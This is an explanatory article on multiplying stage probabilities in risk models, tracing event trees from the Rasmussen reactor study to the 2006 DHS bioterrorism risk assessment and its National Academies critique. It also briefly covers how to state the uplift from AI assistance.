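# Multiplying attack-stage probabilities in models of bioterrorism and AI-assisted biological attack

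## Event trees and the rule for multiplying stages

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people. Such attacks have been too rare for analysts to estimate the chance of another from past records, as insurers do with car crashes. Analysts therefore split an attack into stages that the attackers must complete, such as planning, acquisition, production and release. They give each stage a probability of success and multiply the probabilities together. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built its 2006 assessment of biological threats this way, and researchers now use the same method to estimate how much an AI system's help would increase the danger.

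The method came from nuclear engineering, and so did the first hard lessons about how it fails.

### From reactor accidents to event trees

By 1975 about 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had yet had an accident that released significant radioactivity. The risks therefore "had to be estimated, rather than measured", in the words of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Regulatory staff had judged two estimates from the mid-1960s useless, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) by Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian. One contractor, working from thin operating data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of reactor operation. The other estimate put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶.

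In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead another study of reactor accidents. The study took three years, and engineers still call it the Rasmussen Report. According to Wellock, its main innovation was to combine two kinds of diagram. A fault tree, which Bell Labs devised in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, starts from the failure of a system and works back to the broken valves and failed power supplies that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first mishap and works forward, branching at each later event, with a probability on each branch.

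Rasmussen's team adapted the event tree from the decision trees of business schools. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the report, explains that they dropped the word "decision" because a reactor's safety systems run largely on their own. Terrorists, unlike those systems, do make decisions. The appendix begins with a broken pipe in the cooling system. Five things should then happen: the reactor shuts down, emergency water cools the core, sprays clean radioactivity out of the air in the containment building, heat leaves the building, and the building holds. Each can succeed or fail, so the tree has 2⁵ = 32 paths from the broken pipe to an ending, and each of these paths is a scenario.

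Many scenarios on such a tree make no physical sense. If the first rush of emergency water fails, the core melts, and it no longer matters whether the later, slower cooling would have worked. Removing impossible branches from one version of the tree cut the number of scenarios from 32 to 12. So the engineers were already considering how each event affects later ones when they drew the tree.

DHS adopted both the event tree and the wider practice around it, probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates risk by multiplying each scenario's probability by its consequence and summing over all scenarios. The National Academies' 2008 review of the DHS work, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, traced the method's foundations to the Rasmussen Report. DHS credited later reactor studies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's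 *Severe Accident Risks* (1990).

### The chain rule

Take an attack with four stages, A to D. The end-to-end probability is the probability that one attempt passes all of them, and the chain rule of probability gives it:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

The upright bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the conditional probability that an attempt passes B given that it has already passed A. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Repeating this step for C and then D gives the whole formula. The derivation assumes nothing about terrorists or reactors, so the rule always holds, for any number of stages in any order. The stages are put in chronological order only because people find it easier to judge a step when they know what came before it.

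A shorter formula looks almost the same:

P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D)

Here each figure is the unconditional probability that a randomly chosen attempt would pass that stage, whatever happened at the others. The product of these figures equals the end-to-end probability if the stages are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the chance of passing another. Drawing a tree does not require that assumption, and Rasmussen's team wrote that "the form of the tree does not imply independence among failure events". The assumption enters when someone assigns numbers to the branches without asking what they are conditional on.

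Suppose the conditional probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.8 for D. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 pass A, 100 of those pass B, 10 pass C and 8 pass D. The end-to-end probability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8%. The other 992 attempts fail, 800 at A, 100 at B, 90 at C and 2 at D. The 0.5 for B applies only to the 200 attempts that passed A.

### From one attempt to a decade

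An end-to-end probability describes a single attempt. To estimate risk over a period of time, an analyst also needs the initiation rate, which is the number of attempts expected to begin in that period. The DHS tree starts with this rate. The National Academies committee treats it as a Poisson rate, the standard model for events that have many opportunities to occur but are very unlikely to occur at any one of them.

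With five attempts a decade and a 0.008 chance of success for each, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.008 = 0.04 a decade, or one every 250 years. The chance of at least one success in a decade is slightly lower, at 1 − 0.992⁵ ≈ 3.9%, because a decade with two successes counts only once. If five is only the average and the number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.04), which is also about 3.9%. The two measures differ more when attempts are common. At 100 attempts a decade, the expected number of successes is 0.8 and the chance of at least one is about 55%.

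The 3.9% figure, unlike the expected number of 0.04, also assumes that the attempts are independent of one another. If one group makes all five attempts and learns as it goes, the later attempts should have a higher probability of success than the first, and both figures have to change.

The last step is to add consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that a full success kills 1,000 people and an attempt that fails only at the last stage kills 50. The expected deaths per attempt are then 0.008 × 1,000 + 0.002 × 50 = 8.1, or 40.5 for a decade with five attempts. No decade would have 40.5 deaths. In about 95 decades out of 100 nobody would die, and in most of the rest the toll would be 50 or 1,000. The committee's glossary, the National Academies' *Lexicon*, warns that an expected value is often a number that can never occur, and recommends the term "expected deaths" over the vaguer "expected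 risk".

Multiplying probability by consequence treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to one certain death, which may not reflect what people care about. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought the public minded a single large accident more than many small ones. Wellock recounts that the limit Farmer proposed for reactors in 1967 was deliberately stricter on catastrophes.

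### Common-cause failure

Engineers learned early that multiplying failure probabilities as if parts were independent gives too low a result when the parts can fail from the same cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Loss of electric power is the obvious example in a reactor, since emergency cooling, heat removal and air cleaning all need power, so Rasmussen's team gave power its own place on the event tree. Other links were harder to see, such as the single storage tank that supplied three separate water systems in one reactor type.

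The team handled this by giving the same failure different probabilities on different paths, as the chain rule requires. In that reactor type, one control system started both the air-cleaning and the heat-removal equipment. On a path where air cleaning had worked, the control system must have worked too, so the probability that heat removal would fail left out control-system failure. On a path where air cleaning had failed, the control system might have been the cause, so the probability had to include that possibility.

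Ignoring such links can produce absurdly low failure estimates. Around 1969, regulators and manufacturers were arguing about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. General Electric put the probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee, put it at about one in 1,000 because he allowed for an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that would disable all the redundant parts together. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

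Numbers of that size are easy to reach. If five backup devices each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 10⁻¹⁵. If a shared defect also disables all five together once in 10,000 times, that chance rises to about 10⁻⁴, 100 billion times higher. Adding a sixth device with the same defect would barely reduce it.

The Rasmussen team's 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000, while officials had long assumed one in a million. Common-cause events were among the main contributors, along with small pipe breaks and human error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published separate material on bounding common-cause failures with the final report, but Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, still found their treatment inadequate, though they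 called the method sound. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow but could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. They advised against using the method for absolute probabilities without adequate data, though they thought it could still set bounds. The commission disowned the Rasmussen report's executive summary. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the Rasmussen study had flagged. The commission's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the accident with rescuing the method.

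An attack requires every stage to succeed, just as a reactor disaster requires every safeguard to fail. In both cases, any factor that affects all the steps in the same direction makes the full sequence more likely than the product of their unconditional probabilities. For attackers, that shared factor is mostly capability, because people with the skill, money and patience to pass one stage are more likely to pass the next.

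A hypothetical set of attempts shows how large the effect can be. A fifth of the attempts come from capable groups, but the average pass rates across the whole set match the numbers used earlier.

| | Share of attempts | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2304 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.0004 |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0464 |

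Multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives 0.008. The true end-to-end probability is 0.0464, nearly six times as high, because almost every success comes from the capable fifth. The chain rule gives the correct result if each stage's pass rate is measured among the attempts that passed the earlier stages. Stage A eliminates most of the weak attempts, so the pass rate at B among those that remain is 0.8 rather than 0.5. Among those that pass both, the rate at C is 0.3625 rather than 0.1.

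Dependence between stages can also make the simple product too high. A group that gets through one stage quickly by cutting corners may reach the next in worse shape. Given only the four unconditional probabilities, the end-to-end probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.1, the smallest of the four. The wording of questions put to experts therefore matters a great deal, because the chance of passing stage C can be very different for everyone who might try than for those who have already passed A and B.

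### Two ways to state uplift

Uplift is the increase in the chance of success that AI help causes. It can be stated as a ratio, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, or as a difference in percentage points. The ratio is like relative risk in epidemiology, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
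|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 11 times | 10 points |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 times | 10 points |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times | 0.1 points |

The first two rows have the same difference, and the first and third have the same ratio. A writer could accurately describe the third row as "eleven times" to alarm readers or as "a tenth of a percentage point" to calm them.

A difference in percentage points is more useful for counting extra successes, because a ten-point rise across 100 attempts means ten more. A ratio is more useful for multiplying stages, since doubling one stage's conditional probability doubles the end-to-end probability if the other conditional probabilities stay the same. But the largest possible ratio depends on the stage's starting probability. Stage D, at 0.8, can rise by a factor of 1.25 at most, while stage C, at 0.1, can rise by a factor of ten. When nobody succeeds without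 AI, which happens easily in a small trial of a hard task, the observed ratio cannot be calculated because its denominator is zero. Since a ratio or a difference alone leaves out information the reader needs, the safest practice is to print both success rates.

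## The seventeen-stage tree in the 2006 DHS assessment

A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. DHS responded in 2006 with an event tree that ran from a terrorist group's first decisions to the government's response after a release. DHS classified its report, but the National Academies committee that reviewed it described the tree stage by stage, and DHS wrote a long rebuttal to the committee's review.

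The assessment covered 28 agents (organisms and toxins that an attacker might use). Its main product was a chart ranking them by expected deaths, because the officials who would use the work had asked for groups of agents in order of risk. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, ran the calculations and employed most of the experts who supplied the probabilities.

### From 17 stages to 500 trees

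The 17 stages fell into six phases: selection, acquisition, production, transport and storage, attack, and response. The terrorists chose the outcome at 12 stages, and at the other five the defenders had a chance to intercept the plot or detect the attack. DHS gave every outcome a probability, which the committee considered a basic mistake for the outcomes the terrorists chose.

Each of the 17 stages had between 2 and 28 possible outcomes, which allows about a billion paths in all, or 36 million for each agent. The committee's figure of about 350 million per agent is ten times higher because it includes an eighteenth stage with ten bands of consequences. The trees DHS solved were much smaller because a plot that fails early has no later stages. One agent had 1,184 scenarios, and the agent with the largest tree had 192,928.

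DHS reported that, once terrorists had chosen an agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of around one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people or more. A scenario that killed 50,000 would add 0.000005 to expected deaths. DHS added up these contributions for each agent.

The one-in-ten-billion figure is the probability of one exact combination of group, target, method and luck. Seventeen branches with a probability of about one in four each multiply to about 10⁻¹⁰. Similarly, any particular bridge hand has a chance of one in 635 billion, although every deal produces some hand. The end-to-end probability is the sum over all the scenarios that get through every stage, so it can be far higher than the probability of any one of them.

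DHS solved the tree for one agent at a time, setting the probability of choosing that agent to 1. It drew a probability for each of the other branches from distributions around the experts' estimates, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and combined the results with estimates of deaths. It did this 500 times for each agent. The spread among the 500 trees represented epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the right probabilities, rather than aleatory uncertainty, which is the chance variation that would remain even if everyone knew them. Finally, DHS weighted each agent's results by the probability that terrorists would choose it.

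Solving the tree by agent is less simple than it looks, because the choice of agent came third, after the type of group and the target. Suppose that two targets are equally likely, and that terrorists would use agent X in nine out of ten attacks on one target but only one in ten on the other. Then 90% of the attacks with X are on the first target. An analyst who sets the probability of X to 1 but leaves the targets at 50–50 gives the second target five times its proper weight. Moving the choice of agent to the front therefore means recalculating the probabilities of the group and the target. The committee asked Alan Washburn, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, for an outside review. Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, could not tell from the DHS documents whether the analysts had recalculated them. (BTRA is the assessment's acronym.)

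### The number of probabilities

According to the committee's table, the probabilities at 14 of the 17 stages could depend on what had happened at earlier stages. Ten of those 14 depended on the first stage, which specified the type of terrorist group and how often it would make attempts. This let DHS give a well-funded group better odds than an amateur one at each of those ten stages.

Dependence between stages increased the number of probabilities the tree needed. The whole tree would have needed 82, one for each outcome of each stage, if all 17 stages had been independent, and more than a billion if every stage had depended on everything before it. The counts in the committee's table add up to about 153,000. For each agent, the committee counted as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities.

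Nearly half of the 5,448 probabilities came from a single production stage. Its probabilities depended on the agent and on four other earlier stages, which had 4, 8, 9 and 3 possible outcomes. For one agent, that makes 864 combinations, and since the production stage had three outcomes, DHS needed 2,592 probabilities for it. DHS would have needed about 41,000 if it had not judged some earlier stages irrelevant to this one.

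The opening stage and two of the stages at which defenders could intercept the plot did not depend on any earlier stage. A third interception stage depended only on where production took place. A state-backed team and an amateur working in the same place therefore faced the same odds at all three interception stages. DHS also treated the interceptions as independent of one another, as reactor engineers had once treated backup devices. If poor intelligence makes defenders miss a plot at one stage, they are more likely to miss it at the next, but the tree could not represent this.

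DHS could not interview experts about all 153,000 probabilities, so it took shortcuts. Washburn described the one for the choice of agent. The first two stages led to 32 combinations of group and target, each with 28 possible agents, which made 896 branches. DHS asked the experts for one figure per agent, an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists", and then filled in each branch with either zero or a number proportional to its agent's figure.

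This rule can produce a result that differs from the expert's own estimate. Suppose an expert thinks terrorists would choose agents X and Y equally often, that two targets are equally likely, and that Y is useless against one of them. Under the rule, X is used in every attack on that target and half the attacks on the other, which makes 75% of attacks instead of 50%. The rule also keeps the ratio between any two agents' probabilities the same for every target where both are possible, which removes most of the dependence that the tree was supposed to allow. DHS then adjusted the figures with formulas that accounted for each agent's lethality and other factors. Washburn asked whether an expert who already knew an agent's lethality should change the answer to compensate.

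For the rest of the tree, the committee saw no evidence that the experts had done the analysis their answers required. To estimate the probability of a terrorist's choice late in a plot, an expert has to think through the whole decision, which the committee considered very difficult for so complex a process.

### The repeated-attack formula

The committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report, but its final report was much harsher. The summary from the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that convened the committee, cited mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results" and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

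DHS (2008) replied to a draft it had received in January 2008, so its page references and some of its quotations come from that draft, not the published book. It said it could find only three passages that might describe real mathematical errors, and that only one did. It also said the committee had reviewed the wrong model of disease spread, one DHS had presented at a meeting as a proposal for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 assessment used a model of that kind for only 6 of the 28 agents.

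The error DHS acknowledged was at Stage 16, where a group that has succeeded once may attack again. If each further attack succeeds with probability p, and the group stops at its first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p). The committee found that DHS had used two other formulas.

| Formula | Where it appeared | Expected attacks when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
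| 1 + p/(1 + p)² | the 2006 DHS report | 1.25 |
| 1 + p/(1 − p)² | a worked example from Battelle in 2007 | 91 |
| 1/(1 − p) | the committee's correction | 10 |

The committee had found the error in the report's formula by setting p to 1. The group then never fails, so the number of attacks should be infinite, but the formula gives 1.25. In the attachments to its reply, DHS (2008) explained that this formula was a typing error and that the analysts had instead used the one that gives 91, which DHS agreed was also wrong.

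When p is 0.9, the wrong formula overstates the number of attacks by a factor of nine. The committee chose that value as an illustration, and in a caption in the published book it states that it does not claim the value occurs in any DHS scenario. In the 2006 tree, p averaged 0.64 for plots with production inside the United States and 0.56 for plots with production abroad. The wrong formula gives 5.9 attacks at 0.64 and 3.9 at 0.56, while the right one gives 2.8 and 2.3. At these averages, the wrong formula therefore overstated the number of attacks by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1.

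DHS added that even this error had no effect on the published results, because the chart showed each agent's share of the total risk, and doubling every agent's risk leaves the shares unchanged. That is nearly right, but the error may not have doubled every agent's risk. The formula applied only to groups that repeated their attacks, and according to the committee's table, whether a group did so depended on its type. A group's type also affected its choice of target, which affected its choice of agent. If groups that repeated their attacks favoured one agent and other groups favoured another, the first agent's risk would have come out too high relative to the second, by up to a factor of about two.

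On a logarithmic chart, a factor of two or less would seldom reorder agents that were far apart, though it could swap close neighbours. DHS sent the committee two documents about the error on the same day in May 2007. One says the normalized results were "completely unaffected". The other says more cautiously that the error was "not expected to have changed the agent ranking", which is the better description.

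The committee also objected to the model behind the formula. It argued that after any detected attack, the authorities would respond so strongly that every probability in the tree would change, and DHS would have to estimate them all again. DHS replied that it had partly allowed for this by multiplying the chance of getting past each of three interceptions by 0.9 for follow-up attacks, which cuts the chance of getting past all three by about 27%. Nobody had measured whether that cut was large enough. For its 2008 assessment, DHS asked intelligence analysts directly how many further attacks would succeed.

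A smaller dispute was about what to multiply. The committee said that the deaths from several attacks should be added together, and that multiplying the deaths from one attack by the expected number of attacks gives the wrong distribution. DHS answered that it had multiplied the frequency of attacks, not the deaths per attack. Washburn noted that both methods give the same average. But multiplying the deaths makes ten attacks that kill 100 people each look like one attack that kills 1,000.

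### Normalized results

DHS divided every result by the total average risk from all 28 agents, so that the averages on the chart added up to 1. The committee thought this made the results useless for managing risk. In its example, the United States develops cheap, reliable detectors, teaches people to shelter when an alarm sounds, and so cuts the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, but no normalized result changes. Three agents with expected deaths of 60, 30 and 10 would then have 20, 10 and 3.3, and their shares would still be 60%, 30% and 10%.

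DHS replied that its 2006 report had explained the normalization by saying that DHS expressed each agent's risk relative to the total. It said that officials at the White House and DHS had told the committee they wanted relative risk, and that the normalization could be removed at the push of a button. It also said that a committee member, Stephen Pollock, had helped DHS staff by email to develop a better way to calculate relative risk, which DHS then adopted for 2008.

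The reply about the explanation addresses only part of the complaint. DHS had described how it calculated the constant but had not printed its value, and without that number nobody could turn the shares back into expected deaths or check them against anything. DHS's point about its readers is stronger. Shares are enough for someone who has a fixed budget for vaccines and drugs and wants to know which agents to start with, but they don't help in deciding how large the budget should be or whether the money would do more good against some other danger. The committee asked only for a sense of the absolute numbers' magnitude and doubted that anyone could produce precise ones.

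Normalizing by the total also hid the error in DHS's repeated-attack formula, and this was the department's main defence of the formula. If DHS had published expected deaths, as the committee wanted, its figures for repeated attacks would have been about twice what it intended.

### Removing and merging stages

The committee advised DHS to drop Stage 1, the frequency of attempts, and Stage 16, the potential for repeated attacks, and to merge other stages wherever it could without losing realism. The committee thought five of the production stages looked like "a somewhat artificial taxonomy" and two of the interception stages might be combined. It saw one possible reason for the detail, which was that the stages might match the steps that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center look for when they evaluate a plot, but nobody had briefed the committee on that.

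In theory, merging stages should not change the overall probability. If a group passes one stage with probability 0.1 and the next with probability 0.8, it passes the merged stage with probability 0.08. In practice, people may give inconsistent answers to the long and short versions of a question, a problem that is clearer in estimates of nuclear terrorism.

Dropping Stage 1 causes a problem that merging does not. Some of the probabilities in ten later stages depended on it, and it was the only stage that recorded what kind of group was attacking. Without it, the analysts would have to either make those later stages depend on one another, which requires more probabilities, or multiply averages over capable and incapable groups, which made the answer nearly six times too low in the earlier example.

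Washburn described a way around this while making a different point. The rates at Stage 1 are equivalent to an overall rate of attempts together with each type of group's share of those attempts. DHS could therefore take the overall rate out of the tree, multiply by it at the end, and keep the type of group as the first branch. That would answer most of the committee's objection to Stage 1 without losing the information about who was attacking.

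The committee recommended a less detailed model because, it said, the experts could not support the detail already there. DHS instead added detail. For 2008 it kept the frequency of attempts and the repeated attacks, and asked intelligence analysts to estimate both. It also planned to add more agents, including some that attack livestock and crops, and more detailed models of consequences.

Alongside the tree, DHS had carried out a much simpler multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several measures and combines the scores. DHS said that this method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the tree's ranking, and complained that the committee had barely mentioned it, although it took up 58 pages of the 2006 report. The agreement is some reassurance that the ranking did not depend on an arithmetic error in the tree. It would be stronger evidence if the two analyses had used separate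 judgments, because two methods that start from the same mistaken beliefs about an agent will tend to agree. The agreement also does not show whether the tree's probabilities were right, because the scoring method does not produce any.

The result also supports the committee's case for a simpler tree. If a scoring exercise can reproduce three-quarters of the ranking, the thousands of probabilities mattered mainly for the remaining quarter, the agents whose places were least certain.

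### Whether only the averages matter

The committee recommended that experts stop supplying distributions for the branch probabilities. An expert might say that a branch had a probability of about 0.3, probably between 0.1 and 0.6, and DHS would draw 500 values from a distribution with an average of 0.3. The committee said this was unnecessary because using 0.3 itself would give the same overall distribution of deaths.

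The argument starts with a single stage. If outcome 1 leads to 100 deaths and outcome 2 to none, the expected number of deaths is 100 times the probability of outcome 1. If that probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the expected number is either 20 or 40, which averages to 30, the same result as using the average probability of 0.3. Using the average probability also gives the same result for the chance of any particular number of deaths. The committee's main-text proof covers one stage of this kind.

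An appendix to the report, Wilson and Pollock's *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities*, extends the claim to two stages. Its small tree has a choice of agent followed by a choice of target, which gives four scenarios. The three uncertain probabilities have distributions with averages of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Wilson and Pollock calculated the distribution of deaths in four ways. One method drew a million random scenarios, another copied the DHS procedure with its 500 draws, and the other two used only the average probabilities. All four gave nearly the same curve.

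The results had to agree because the computer code draws each of the three probabilities separately, so a high value for one never makes a high value for another more likely. Washburn had written in his review that the averages are enough "as long as there is no dependence between the branch probabilities at different nodes". He was satisfied that the 2006 assessment met this condition, since DHS had drawn the probabilities at different points of the tree independently. DHS agreed that the mathematics was correct. The committee was therefore right about the tree as DHS had built it, but the example could not test whether DHS should have drawn the probabilities independently.

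An attempt might have to pass two stages, each of which experts consider equally likely to have a success probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25.

If the experts' errors at the two stages are unrelated, there are four equally likely cases. The products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, and they average 0.25, as the committee's rule predicts. If the experts instead make one mistake that affects both stages, such as misjudging how competent terrorists are, then both probabilities are 0.1 or both are 0.9. The product is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.81, and the average is 0.41, even though the probabilities for each stage considered alone are the same as before. In general, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together. Here the covariance is 0.16.

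The difference grows with the number of stages.

| Stages, each 0.1 or 0.9 | Separate errors | One shared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.328 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.174 | about 180 |

These numbers are extreme to make the effect easy to see. If each stage's probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, a shared error raises the two-stage answer only from 0.25 to 0.26, but it triples the ten-stage answer. DHS used smooth distributions with a single peak, so its results would have moved less than those in the table, but its tree had 17 stages, and the effect grows with the number of stages.

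Some terrorist groups are more capable than others at every stage, and DHS could represent such differences through the first stage of its tree. The experts could also be wrong about every group in the same way, even if all the groups were identical. DHS had no similar way to represent these shared errors, although most of the experts worked for the same contractor and presumably had much the same picture of terrorists in mind.

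An expert who answered in strict conditional probabilities would avoid the problem. Before any attempt, the chance of passing the first stage is 0.5. A pass is evidence that the stages are easy, and it raises the probability that both have a 0.9 chance of success, rather than 0.1, from 50% to 90%. The chance of passing the second stage is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. But to answer 0.82, the expert has to treat the imagined success at the first stage as evidence about how hard the second stage is. Someone who simply thinks the second stage is about 50–50 will answer 0.5, and the product will be 0.25.

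DHS also defended its distributions by arguing that using averages alone would "grossly overstate our confidence in risk results". The error bars showed which agents differed clearly in risk, and DHS used them to sort the agents into tiers. Without them, officials might have taken a ranking from 1 to 28 at face value. The committee had said that no analysis in the assessment used the extra information in the distributions, but DHS had the stronger argument on this point, because an average doesn't show how certain an agent's rank is.

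The error bars were less reliable than that defence suggests. DHS had also told the committee that experts rarely supplied enough information to set the width of a distribution. When they did not, the analysts by default made the distribution as wide as it could be with a single peak. Much of the uncertainty on the chart therefore came from this default rather than from the experts. Washburn pointed out that the bars also left out the randomness of an actual attack, which made them too narrow, especially for contagious diseases.

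Independent draws make the error bars even narrower when the real errors are shared, because high values at some stages cancel low values at others, more reliably as the number of stages increases. Suppose a tree has ten stages, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. With independent draws, on average only about one tree in 500 would have all ten values high or all ten low. If the errors are shared, every tree would, and the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile would run from one in ten billion to about one in three.

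The other two passages that DHS had examined as possible errors also concerned these draws. The committee believed that DHS had given each branch its own distribution, so the probabilities of the branches at one point in the tree might not add up to 1. DHS explained that it had drawn a share for the first branch, then drawn the second branch's share of what was left, and so on, and had given the last branch the remainder. This method guarantees a total of 1, so DHS was right to reject the criticism.

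DHS used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of draws evenly across the range of each uncertain quantity. The committee saw no evidence that the method had worked well in this assessment. DHS showed that it does not bias the averages, but conceded that it had not checked whether 500 draws were enough for so many uncertain quantities.

Normalized results are less exposed to shared errors than absolute ones, because a mistake that raises every agent's risk by the same factor cancels out of the shares, as much of the error in the repeated-attack formula did. But agents may have different numbers of uncertain stages. Suppose one agent's attack has to pass two stages of the 0.1-or-0.9 kind and another's has to pass four, with everything else equal. The first agent looks four times as dangerous as the second if the errors are separate, but only 1.25 times as dangerous if they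 are shared.

Pollock, who worked on the appendix, had raised a related question in a September 2006 email to DHS. He was not sure whether DHS's way of questioning experts could capture realistic dependence among agents, if there was any. DHS could have tested the effect with its existing sampling. In each of the 500 trees, it could have drawn one value for how far the experts overrate or underrate terrorists' competence and moved all the related stage probabilities up or down together. That would have required distributions of the kind the committee wanted DHS to stop collecting.

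## Whether attackers' choices can be given fixed probabilities

DHS modelled the terrorists' decisions in its 2006 tree as chance events, much as a reactor analyst models a valve that may stick. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, objects that terrorists watch the defences and pick the targets and methods most likely to bring the results they want. Unlike reactor parts, terrorists may well respond to guards at one target by attacking another.

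In its draft, which DHS quoted in its reply, the committee objected that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst would state what the terrorists want, what they know and what they can do, and calculate their choice from that.

### A defence that moves the attack

Suppose that attackers can take path A or path B, and that a success by either would kill the same number of people. The end-to-end probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.010 by path A and 0.008 by path B. The government can pay for a defence that cuts the probability for path A to 0.001.

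An analyst who fixes the chance that the attacker chooses each path at 50% calculates a risk of 0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.009 before the defence and 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.0045 after it, so the risk halves. An attacker who knows the figures and takes the better path would use A before the defence, at 0.010, and B after it, at 0.008, so the risk falls by only 20%.

If the government instead keeps the defence secret and the attacker goes on using A, the chance of success drops from 0.010 to 0.001, a 90% cut. An attacker who sees the defence and refuses any path with less than a 0.009 chance of success would give up, reducing the risk to zero. The two paths have the same success probabilities in all four cases; only the assumption about the attacker differs.

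The chain rule allows an analyst to use choice probabilities that depend on the defences. But experts would then have to supply a new set for every defence officials might consider, on top of the roughly 153,000 probabilities the tree already needed. Without these sets, the tree can at best describe the risk under today's defences. Officials cannot use it to estimate how much a new defence would reduce that risk, which is what the committee most wanted DHS to use it for.

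### The DHS reply

DHS answered that its numbers already took the attackers' aims into account, because the intelligence analysts who judged terrorists' choices had considered how terrorists decide, what they want and the likely consequences. By the department's account, Gregory Parnell, the committee's chair, and Gerald Brown, another member, argued at a meeting in February 2007 that fixed probabilities could not represent an intelligent adversary. Pollock interrupted to say that an analyst could well have worked through the terrorists' decision and expressed the result as one probability. DHS complained that the committee's report left this view out.

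The published chapter is milder than the draft that DHS responded to. The draft said that the 2006 assessment "does not consider" intelligent adversaries, while the final version says that it does not "properly model" them. The draft also said that the committee's own decision model resolved all the major deficiencies, but the final version says only that it has the potential to. The committee kept its claim that DHS had estimated terrorists' choices without regard to consequences, although DHS had called that claim incorrect.

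Pollock's point is correct but limited. A good analyst could produce reasonable choice probabilities for the defences in place on the day of the interview, but those probabilities would be out of date once the government bought a defence like the one on path A. The shortcut Washburn described, in which DHS spread one preference figure for each agent across many branches, also left analysts little room to reason about each situation separately.

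The department's second argument was against the committee's alternative, which assumes that terrorists choose the most damaging attack available and therefore know which one it is. DHS pointed out that the US government, after years of work on consequence models, could not always predict an attack's effects, and that even a technically skilled group was unlikely to carry out comparable analysis. Terrorists' aims are also hard to reduce to a single quantity. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect* from each choice, which nobody had. DHS found it odd that a committee worried about how much data the tree needed would recommend a model that needed more.

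### Solving the tree backwards

The committee proposed four changes that would turn the DHS event tree into what it called the Bioterrorist Decision Model. One is to assume that terrorists always choose the branch with the highest expected damage, instead of dividing their attempts among the branches. Two more follow the committee's advice to drop the probability distributions and the stages for the frequency of attempts and repeated attacks. The last adds a simple model of consequences at the end of each path. The tree describes the attack from the terrorists' side, and it treats American countermeasures as chance events because the terrorists cannot be sure of them.

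An appendix to the review, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, by Brown and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, adds the defender's choices. It calls the DHS tree descriptive and its own model prescriptive, because its model is meant to recommend how to spend a limited budget. The defender moves first and buys defences too large to hide from the attacker. The attacker then chooses the most damaging attack those defences allow, and the defender limits the damage with the defences it has already bought.

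*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) uses the same order of moves in a decision tree, with uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. Its bioterrorism example uses invented data, so the results illustrate the method and do not estimate any real risk.

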